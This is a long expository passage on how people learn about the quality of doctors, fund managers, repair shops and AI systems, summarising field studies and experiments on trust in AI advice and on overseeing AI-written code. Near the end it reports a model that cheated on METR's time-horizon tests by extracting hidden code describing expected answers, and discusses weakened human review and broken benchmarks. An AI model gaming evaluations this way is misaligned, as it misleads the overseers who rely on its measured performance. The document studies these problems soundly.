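Patients face much the same problem as farmers, because many illnesses clear up whoever treats them. Suppose 90% of a good clinician's fever patients recover within a week, and 85% of a poor one's. A family would need to see about 270 cases to reach odds of 19 to 1 that a good clinician is good, by the method used for the garage. A village of a hundred families with three cases each a year would see that many in less than a year if everyone shared their results. But a clinician who attracted the sickest patients would still look worse than he was, like the garage that attracted old cars.

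The economist Kenneth Leonard studied whether households in rural Tanzania can learn about the quality of clinicians. In 2002, he and two colleagues found that sick people often bypassed nearby health centres for facilities with better consultations and prescribing. His later work, including a 2009 paper with Sarah Adelman and Timothy Essam, found signs that households do learn about clinicians, partly from other people's experience.

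Leonard inferred this learning mainly from where patients went for treatment, and compared their choices with separate assessments of the care. This comparison is stronger evidence than the choices alone, since patients who knew nothing about quality would have no reason to travel further for it. But it doesn't show how fast they learned or whether they updated their beliefs as much as Bayes' rule required. They may also have noticed whether a clinician asked questions and examined them properly, which reveals more about quality than a single recovery does.

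### Surgeons after a death

Doctors act as clients when they refer patients to surgeons. Heather Sarsons used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to study how doctors' referrals to a surgeon changed after one of their patients had an unusually good or bad result. Referrals fell after a patient's death, and fell more sharply if the surgeon was a woman. After a good result, they rose more if the surgeon was a man.

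Doctors seem to have read the same outcome differently for men and women, giving men more credit for a success and women more blame for a failure. If doctors had only known less about the women, their weaker priors would explain the larger drop in referrals after a death. But weaker priors should also have produced a larger rise after a success, and the rise was smaller. After a bad experience with one female surgeon, doctors also became less likely to refer patients to other women in the same specialty, while Sarsons found no such effect for men.

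She inferred the doctors' beliefs from their referrals. But a doctor might stop referring patients to a surgeon because other patients have heard about the death, or because a second death would be hard to explain, even if the doctor's own opinion of the surgeon has hardly changed. The doctor could then seem to have overreacted. These motives don't easily explain the difference between male and female surgeons, unless patients and colleagues judge surgeons in the same uneven way.

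### Patients who keep the same drug

Gregory Crawford and Matthew Shum (2005) studied Italian patients who took drugs for stomach ulcers. A drug that suits one patient may do little for another, so patients and their doctors have to learn by trying drugs. In Crawford and Shum's model, each prescription provides some evidence about how well the drug relieves that patient's symptoms and how likely it is to cure the ulcer. They estimated the priors, noise and preferences that best explained which drugs patients took and when they switched or stopped.

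The study found that drugs' effects differed considerably between patients, and that learning removed much of the loss from not knowing which drug was best. But it can't show whether patients update too slowly, because the researchers didn't ask patients what they believed and the model assumes that patients follow Bayes' rule. A tendency to discount evidence could therefore show up as a stronger prior.

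Loyalty makes it even harder to infer patients' beliefs from their choices. A patient may suspect that another drug would be slightly better but stay with the current one to avoid another doctor's visit and the risk of two bad weeks. A researcher who leaves this reluctance to switch out of the model will mistake it for confidence in the drug or slow learning.

A researcher can try to separate the cost of switching from what clients believe by comparing existing clients with new ones who face the same options. Benjamin Handel did this in 2013 with health insurance at a large American firm. New employees chose differently from established colleagues who had picked their plans when prices were different. Handel estimated that employees behaved as though switching plans cost them roughly $2,000. Some established employees may not have noticed that prices had changed, and the estimate includes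 such inattention as well as the trouble of switching, so even this comparison doesn't isolate what people believed.

### A hundred years of returns

Investors get frequent, precise feedback, but luck determines most of it. Suppose a fund manager's true skill adds 1% a year to the market's return, while luck moves the result up or down with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After $n$ years, the standard error of the manager's average is $5/\sqrt{n}$. For the edge to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a result reliable, we need

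$$1=2\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad\text{so } n=100$$

A Bayesian who wanted 19-to-1 odds that the manager had this edge rather than none would need even longer, about 147 years on average. Monthly reports wouldn't help, because splitting a year into twelve parts doesn't change how much luck affects the year's return.

Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal (2008) studied how about 3,400 American plan sponsors, the organisations responsible for pension funds, hired and fired investment managers between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but on average those managers no longer beat them after being hired. Sponsors fired managers for various reasons, including poor returns. Where Goyal and Wahal could match a firing with the hiring that followed, they found that sponsors would have done no worse by keeping the old manager.

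Some more arithmetic shows why this is unsurprising. Imagine that a sponsor compares the three-year records of 20 managers, none of whom has any skill. The best record will beat the market by about 5.4% a year on average, through luck alone. Now suppose that managers do differ, with true edges that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. A three-year record then deserves a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+25/3}\approx 0.11$$

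A sponsor who sees a manager beat the market by 5.4% a year should therefore expect the manager to beat it by about 0.6% a year in future. If moving the money costs 2% of the fund, the sponsor will need more than three years to recover that cost.

Sponsors can reasonably prefer the manager with the better record if everything else is equal, but they would be mistaken to expect the record to continue. Goyal and Wahal inferred sponsors' motives from hiring and firing, so their data don't show directly whether sponsors expected this. A pension committee may know that past returns predict little and still choose last year's winner because any other choice would be harder to defend.

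If the sponsors' choices reflected their beliefs, they overreacted to weak evidence. A sponsor who kept an unimpressive manager for ten years would look like a slow learner by comparison, but might have understood how little one can learn from ten years of returns.

### Ratings for computer repairs

A client who can't learn enough from her own experience can look up other people's. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether this helps with computer repairs. They tampered with computers and sent customers to have them repaired at German shops. They therefore knew exactly what was wrong with each machine, and because the repair needed no spare parts, differences in the cost of parts couldn't explain differences in price.

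One wave of the experiment varied what the shops were told about the problem. Some shops received only a request for a repair. Others received a vague diagnosis from a website, or a price limit that matched the diagnosis. The information went by email, so the people who brought in the computers didn't know which version the shop had received and couldn't act differently because of it.

Customers who seemed better informed paid more on average, though they might have hoped that a diagnosis would save the mechanic time or discourage cheating. A rough diagnosis doesn't let a customer check the work, and the shop may infer from it what she already expects to pay. An earlier German experiment found that telling a shop about a visit to another expert didn't lower the price either.

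Online ratings were more useful. They helped identify shops that did suitable work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. This wasn't guaranteed, because computer repair is a credence good. In this experiment 98% of the repairs succeeded, so success did little to distinguish honest shops from dishonest ones. Reviewers can judge whether the staff were friendly and prompt, and perhaps honest shops tend to be better at both.

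Kerschbamer and colleagues found that ratings contain useful information about shops' honesty. They measured what shops did and charged but not what customers believed, so their results don't show whether an ordinary customer would give that information the right weight.

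## Experiments on people judging AI answers

Unlike most field researchers, those who study AI advice in the laboratory can know both how good the provider is and what its clients believe. They can write the AI's answers in advance, decide how many will be wrong, and ask people after each answer how likely the next one is to be right.

### Ten answers on each of three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults do three tasks in random order with help from an AI assistant. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

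Each task had ten trials, for a total of 7,200. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time. They saw the AI's answer even when they hadn't used it, so the feedback wasn't selective. It was also immediate and depended only on the AI.

To calculate how far each answer should have moved a participant, the researchers needed to know her prior strength. They inferred it from hypothetical outcomes. Before each task, she reported her belief about the AI, then what she would believe if its first answer turned out to be right, and what she would believe if it turned out to be wrong. In the beta-binomial model, with a prior strength of $s$, the two hypothetical beliefs differ by

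$$\frac{1}{s+1}$$

wherever she starts. Suppose she starts at 70%, and says that a right answer would take her to 75% and a wrong one to about 58%. The difference is a sixth, so her prior strength is 5. The first real answer should then close a sixth of the gap between her belief and the outcome, and the tenth should close a fifteenth.

On average, participants moved their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as this benchmark required. The slope was 0.52 with the strictest checks on the hypothetical answers, which excluded about half of the data. It was between 0.47 and 0.49 with looser checks, or with an assumed prior strength of 5, 10 or 20 where a participant's hypothetical answers made no sense.

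The hypothetical questions solve an earlier problem, which is that a person who discounts evidence looks like a person with a strong prior. But they make each participant's own predictions the benchmark. A slope of one half means, roughly, that people changed their estimates half as much as they had said they would, and their predictions may be what was wrong. Someone asked to imagine a wrong answer and then give a new number may feel expected to change it noticeably. Careless hypothetical answers would also lower the slope, because random errors in the benchmark weaken its relation to what people actually did.

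Participants' beliefs affected whether they used the AI, but much less sharply than if they had simply gone with whichever they rated higher, the AI or themselves. According to the fitted model, if a participant was equally likely to use the AI or not, raising her belief in the AI from 50% to 90% would raise her chance of using it only to about 68%. The same increase in her confidence in her own ability would lower it to about 35%.

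### Whether trust should carry over

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 percentage points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because, in their view, the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would have started each one afresh.

That is correct only if the user thinks that an AI's skill at one task reveals nothing about its skill at another. A car owner whose garage has botched her brakes has some reason to worry about its work on her gearbox, since the same people will do it. Suppose a user thinks that accuracy varies equally across AI systems on two tasks, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. In a simple model with normal distributions, if she revises her belief about one task by one point, she should revise her belief about the other by $\rho$ points, so a carry-over of 0.3 would be right for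 someone who expected a correlation of 0.3. Anyone who has used both a weak chatbot and a strong one has probably noticed that the strong one is better at most things.

Carrying beliefs over did mislead people in this experiment. The three accuracies were always 30%, 60% and 90%, so an assistant that had done well on one task was bound to do worse on the others, though participants had no way of knowing this. The remaining two accuracies averaged 45% after the picture task and 75% after the grammar task.

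It is also unclear how much participants' beliefs carried over from one task to the next. Participants who trusted automation more tended to start with higher beliefs, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. They would tend to report high beliefs at the end of one task and the start of the next even if the first belief didn't affect the second. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the estimated carry-over fell from 0.30 to 0.04, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

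That comparison probably errs in the opposite direction. Someone who starts her second task unusually optimistic will tend to finish it optimistic, and if she then starts the third at her usual level, the calculation counts this as the reverse of carry-over. The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test because chance decided how accurate the AI had been on the previous task. Ten points more accuracy on that task raised the next starting belief by about 0.9 points, so people who came from the picture task started about 5 points higher than people who came from the grammar task.

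After seeing ten answers, a Bayesian with a prior strength of 10 would move halfway from her prior to the AI's actual record. An effect of 0.9 points in ten would therefore be consistent with a user who expected a correlation of just under 0.2. Some experience carried over, but not enough to show that users were making a mistake.

Generalising from a particular error is harder, because an AI's mistakes don't follow the pattern of a person's. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a right or wrong answer on one question to another question. People did this in consistent, predictable ways, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, didn't always succeed where people would expect them to. When mistakes had serious consequences,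 a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people would choose to give it, because its successes elsewhere had made them overconfident.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Participants lowered their expectations of an AI too much after it failed a maths question that people find easy, and raised them too much after it solved one that people find hard. In a field experiment, users lost more trust in a parenting-advice chatbot after an unhelpful answer that looked unlike a person's than after an equally unhelpful one that looked more human.

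Suppose that competent people get an easy sum wrong 2% of the time and incompetent people 40% of the time. One mistake then has a likelihood ratio of 1/20, so a client who was 50% confident that a person was competent should drop to about 5%. Now suppose that a good AI gets the same sum wrong 10% of the time and a poor one 30%, because an AI's errors have little to do with what people find easy. The ratio is then 1/3, and a client who was 50% confident that the AI was good should drop only to 25%. If she assumes the error rates for people, she will drop to about 5% instead, even though her arithmetic is correct.

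### Reports that didn't move

In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that the participant's reported belief didn't change at all on 67.3% of them and changed by less than five points on another 9%. As with the Norwich students in the double-hurdle model, the average response was low partly because some people gave the same answer twice.

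The slope of about one half is an average over trials with and without movement. The reanalysis separated them in stages.

| Trials included | Slope against the Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|
| All those with a usable benchmark | 0.494 |
| Without the tasks on which "no change" best described the participant's reports | 0.682 |
| Only tasks on which the participant moved at least twice | 0.719 |
| Only trials on which the report moved | 0.949 |

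Biswas and colleagues warn that the trials in the last row aren't a fair sample, because people were more likely to move their reports when the AI's result surprised them. These trials therefore don't show that people learn almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires whenever they learn at all. If people had moved their reports at random, a slope of 0.949 on about a third of the trials would have given an overall slope of about 0.31. The actual figure of 0.494 is higher, probably because people moved their reports on the trials that called for the biggest changes.

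Rounding could produce the same pattern in a person who updates her beliefs half as much as she should. Suppose two results in a row should each raise her belief by 10 points, but each raises it by only 5. If she uses the slider in steps of 10, she doesn't move it after the first result and moves it by 10 after the second. Her response to the second result looks perfectly Bayesian, even though she has moved 10 points in total when she should have moved 20.

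Rounding can just as easily make a good learner look as if she isn't learning. If she is at 70% with a prior strength of 10, the first right answer should raise her belief by less than 3 points. If she is still at 70% by the tenth trial, another right answer should raise it by only 1.5 points. Someone who thinks in multiples of five might reasonably leave the slider where it is both times.

But rounding can mask learning only briefly, because small changes add up. With a prior strength of 10, a participant who starts the grammar task at 70% and sees the AI succeed in three of ten trials should finish at 50%. Some participants never moved the slider in any of the 30 trials. The results they saw were as surprising as everyone else's, and their beliefs were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task.

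Participants who moved at least once also started about 30 points away and finished about 21 points away, closing nearly a third of the gap. A Bayesian with a prior strength of 10 would have closed half of it. The comparison is rough because prior strengths differed between people, but it suggests that even participants who responded to the evidence learned rather slowly over a whole task.

The researchers also compared 18 models of how a participant's reports changed over the ten trials. A model with no change fitted best in 36% of cases, and a delta rule with separate learning rates for successes and failures fitted best in 26%. These classifications aren't very reliable. When the researchers simulated people who followed the two-rate rule, the same comparison identified the correct model only 40% of the time. The ten trials show that many reports stayed the same, but they are too few to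 explain why.

### Assistants that were always wrong

Most people who ask an AI a question don't find out immediately whether the answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing people who found out immediately with people who didn't.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Students got about half of the questions wrong. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. After each conversation, the student answered again and learned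 which answer was correct.

In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. The fifth conversation tested how much the students would rely on it. The assistant disagreed with each student about a question they had felt unsure about, and it was right for about half of the students in each group. It persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

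The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who received no feedback. The assistant persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them respectively, so its record made no visible difference.

Jones and colleagues ran the two experiments at different times with different students, which might have explained the contrast. So in a third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the last question much harder for the assistant by having it always argue for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Half of the students saw only a one-line hint from the assistant instead of having a conversation with it.

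| Last question | Feedback | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Student sure and correct, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
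| Student sure and correct, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students clearly learned which assistant to trust. Without it, the always-wrong assistant persuaded slightly more of them than the always-right one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Learning about the assistant didn't protect students from its mistakes. Among students whose assistant had always been right, 38% of those without feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 67% of those with feedback. The students with feedback had good reason to trust the assistant more after four right answers, but it then gave a wrong one. They had also learned that they'd been confidently wrong on two questions, which Jones and colleagues had chosen for that reason. Some of the extra reliance may therefore reflect lower confidence in their own answers. This doesn't affect the comparison between 67% and 21%,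 since both groups had learned the same thing about themselves.

It may seem obvious that students who followed an assistant after four straight errors were learning too slowly. In the first experiment, however, it depends on what they believed beforehand. They rated their confidence in their original answer at 21% on average, on a scale where zero meant having no idea. If we take this literally, they gave their own answer about a 60% chance of being right. Someone who had expected the assistant to be right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 10, should still put it at

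$$\frac{9+0}{10+4}\approx 64\%$$

after four errors, which is a little better than her own chances. With a prior strength of 4, she should put it at 45% and ignore it. Jones and colleagues didn't measure prior strength, so the 61% can't show which of these students were reasoning badly. The assistant had also given them an argument, which they might have judged on its merits.

People relied heavily on the AI from the start, so a good record could raise their reliance only a little, and they mostly learned to trust it less. This goes against the idea that people begin by doubting an AI and come to depend on it as it proves reliable.

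### Agreement in place of feedback

The experiments with human advisers showed that a client who never sees the right answers can still judge an adviser by how often he agrees with her. The students without feedback could not judge the assistant this way in the first four conversations, because Jones and colleagues had arranged for it to agree with each student exactly twice, whatever its record. An assistant that was always right agreed with her two correct answers, and one that was always wrong agreed with her two mistakes. Two agreements were therefore equally likely from either assistant, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

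Students could still have learned from the assistant's arguments, and they did notice some of the false ones. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with a student during the first four questions, it persuaded her 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet students who had resisted the always-wrong assistant relied on it just as much at the end.

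To see a possible reason, suppose a student counts the assistant as right whenever they end up with the same answer. An always-right assistant gets credit for its two agreements and, on average, for 1.6 of its two disagreements, so it scores 3.6 out of 4. An always-wrong assistant gets credit for both agreements and about one disagreement, so it scores about 3 out of 4. If the student had expected 80% accuracy, with a prior strength of 10, she should now estimate accuracy at 83% for the always-right assistant and 78% for the always-wrong one. An experiment of this size would have difficulty detecting the effect of such a small difference on reliance.

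On this account, the students misattributed credit rather than being slow: they credited the assistant for agreeing with wrong answers. Their opinions in the second experiment fit this. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had said something incorrect, students gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. They had noticed some difference, but much less than there was, and it didn't affect whom they followed.

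In 2021, Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin studied agreement as a substitute for feedback in three experiments with earlier kinds of machine-learning model. When people knew nothing about a model's accuracy, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This rule is sensible for people whose confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

Judging an assistant by whether it agrees with one's own confident answers works badly when that confidence is misplaced. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On questions like these, an assistant that is always right will agree with a confident client 55% of the time, and one that is always wrong will agree 45% of the time. By the method used for the garage, a client with an always-right assistant would need about 147 such questions to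 reach odds of 19 to 1 that it wasn't always wrong. Jones and colleagues chose questions that tend to trick people, so agreement should be more informative in everyday use. But people often consult an AI because they don't know much about the subject.

### The same record from a human

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared an AI assistant with human advisers. They recruited American adults online and paired some with GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and others with another participant assigned an answer to argue for. The advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone received feedback. Nobody was told whether the adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it wasn't.

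Over the whole experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. The AI already had an advantage in first conversations. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in those conversations, the participant ended up siding with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

A better track record made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

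People may have been right to react less to four correct answers out of four from a human adviser than from the AI, because they had also seen how the advisers argued for those answers. Even when human advisers were arguing for the truth, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A client who hears a right answer with a foolish explanation may reasonably attribute it to luck. Here she would have been correct, because the researchers had assigned the answers, and about half of the time the adviser had originally chosen the other one.

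These advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, so the result doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a doctor or a mechanic. A fairer test would compare an AI with a human expert who has the same record and gives equally good explanations. Participants may also believe that an AI behaves more consistently than a person, which would justify giving its record more weight.

### Records, confidence and explanations

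These experiments support feedback on individual answers more clearly than any other remedy, at least for an assistant that is usually wrong. Daehwan Ahn and colleagues (2024) compared feedback with explanations in experiments where about 1,500 people made predictions with an AI's help. Learning the outcomes affected people's trust more, and more reliably, than seeing how the AI had reached its predictions. Neither improved the predictions' accuracy much.

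Letting people question an AI about its advice may even do harm. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju in which conversations meant to help people understand an AI's advice could make them rely on it too much. Similarly, in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that was wrong persuaded people far more often through conversations than through one-line hints.

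Another approach is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tried this in 2020 and found that people's trust followed the AI's accuracy more closely from case to case, but their joint decisions with the AI were no more accurate. A warning that the AI is unsure helps only if the person can do better, and people tend to be unsure about many of the same cases. The stated confidence also has to be honest, and the assistants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues would hardly have admitted doubt about the false answers they were arguing for.

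In experiments published in 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that people's trust in an AI depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Lu and Yin found that an overall accuracy figure also changed how much the AI's agreement with people influenced them. This suggests that a cumulative record could partly replace agreement as a way of judging an AI.

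Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running count of verified answers, such as eight out of ten, but they didn't test it. The count would save people from having to remember, and it would show how little evidence they had. They might still use the evidence incorrectly, though, since people in the bead experiments favoured recent beads even with the full record on the screen.

Jones and colleagues point out that advice about money, diet or careers may take a long time to prove right or wrong, that the outcome of a job application depends on much besides the AI that helped with it, and that some questions never get a definite answer. Their experiments compared prompt, certain feedback with no feedback, and everyone in the three-task experiment received prompt, certain feedback, so neither design can show how people learn about an AI from late or confounded results.

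Even an ideal Bayesian would learn slowly from results like these. Suppose a job-seeker gets interviews from 10% of her applications if her AI assistant writes ordinary letters, and 15% if it writes excellent ones. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94, so it should lower her probability that the letters are excellent from 50% to about 49%. If they are excellent, she would need about 240 applications on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 that they are.

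## Overseers of AI systems in use

An overseer is a person who must judge whether an AI system's outputs are good enough to accept. Examples include a programmer deciding whether to keep AI-written code and a manager deciding whether to keep paying for the AI. Overseers have no list of correct answers, so researchers can seldom compare overseers' beliefs with the truth, although a trial with programmers is an exception.

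### Twenty percent faster or nineteen percent slower

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI saved time for 16 programmers. The programmers worked on large software projects they had known for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

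Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the trial, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting an average saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers' forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which they had no direct way to see. Someone who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it.

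Even a programmer who had timed every task would have learned little from their own record. The trial's 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. One programmer did only about a sixteenth of the tasks, so an interval based on their tasks alone would have been roughly four times as wide on a logarithmic scale. For a programmer with typical results, it would have run from a 36% saving in time to more than a doubling.

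On that scale, the programmers' average belief moved about 11% of the way from the forecast to the truth. That is the right amount for someone who began 95% sure that AI would save between 5% and 39%. Someone whose 95% interval ran from a 58% saving to a 37% loss should have closed nearly half the gap and ended up believing in a saving of about 6%. The trial shows that the programmers were still wrong after many hours of experience, which had hardly helped. It can't show that they updated too slowly, because it didn't measure how sure they were.

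### The next trial

The slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

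Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR still thinks programmers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that the new estimates are too low. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

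The researchers' own feedback was therefore selective, since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives METR's overall estimate as a 6% speed-up, and raises it to about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour large speed-ups. The first trial had this problem too. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* says he held back tasks that were important, daunting, or large and open-ended.

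A programmer who accepted the first trial's result and never looked again would probably have been wrong within a year. One who ignored the result and kept believing in a 20% saving would have been close to the second trial's estimate for the same group, but only by luck. When quality changes this fast, an overseer has to discount old evidence heavily, even if it came from a randomised trial.

Surveying people about how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026), which surveyed AI users, calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. The programmers in the first trial struggled with such a question.

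### More code and no more users

Managers often judge AI by what they can count, such as *commits*, the small steps in which programmers save their work. A commit leaves a record whether or not anyone uses the code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones and compared their later output. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, projects increased by 50% and released software by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

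An overseer who watched only commits would conclude that AI had nearly tripled her team's output. If she watched releases, she would put the gain at 30%, and if she watched how much people used the software, she might see no gain. A careless AI can produce as many commits as a careful one. If either kind would nearly triple the count, the count has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she can't use it to tell which kind she has, however long she watches.

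Releases can mislead her in the other direction. Demirer and colleagues attribute the small gain to human work further down the chain, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. To see what that implies, let $A$ be the amount of coding and $H$ the amount of human work, set both to 1 before AI, and suppose for simplicity that they matter equally. Output is then

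$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If coding rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. A manager who judged the AI by releases would hardly notice a great improvement in it, because her own staff's work would limit the number of releases.

### What a merge rate measures

Programmers propose code for a shared project by submitting a *pull request*. Colleagues can review the code before they *merge* it into the project, and someone can *revert* it (undo the change) if it causes trouble. The share of code that a team merges and the share it later reverts therefore look like measures of quality.

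*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company that had told its staff to double their output. By April 2026, developers were submitting 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. The merge rate stayed flat, and there were only 1.4 times as many reverts. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the company got nearly twice as much work of the same quality or better.

During the study, however, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because developers also submitted more pull requests, the number without a human reviewer rose from 11 to about 58 for every 100 that a developer originally submitted. The researchers warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated.

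Suppose that 15% of pull requests are bad, that people review 89% of all pull requests, and that reviewers stop two thirds of the bad ones they see. About 9% of all pull requests then fail to merge. Now suppose people review only 68%. About 9% will still fail to merge if the bad share has risen to nearly 20%. The merge rate is unchanged, but the share of pull requests that are both bad and merged has risen from 6% to 11%. With 1.8 times the volume, the number of bad pull requests merged has more than tripled.

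This example leaves out the automated reviewers, which may catch many of the errors. The slow growth in reverts is also some evidence against an effect as large as the example's. But a revert happens only after somebody notices the fault, so it comes late, and it may never come if fewer people read the code. The company's human reviewers had not simply stopped caring, since pull requests written by AI received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

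The decline in human attention seems to be widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period studied, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a human review, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code. Because comments fell for both kinds of code, it is more likely that people were reading less closely than that the code had improved. However, some of the code without traceable AI use may also have been AI-assisted.

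### Broken tests

An overseer who doesn't trust her own impressions can look up how an AI performs on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching from SWE-bench Verified to another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

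An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and judged 200 broken, while experienced engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

Some of the flawed tests lower scores because they require details that the instructions never mention, and so reject good code. Others raise scores because they check too little and accept unfinished code. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. If it passed all the broken tasks, it solved only 72% of the sound ones. Its true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%, and running the same test again wouldn't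 narrow the range.

Even with sound tasks, a researcher has to decide what counts as success. METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
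|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. In Bayesian terms, METR's own test provided so little information that its conclusion depended on its prior. An overseer who wants to hand over long jobs should probably prefer the lowest figure, because a job that the AI only appears to have done is no use to her. That figure may be much too low for someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means.

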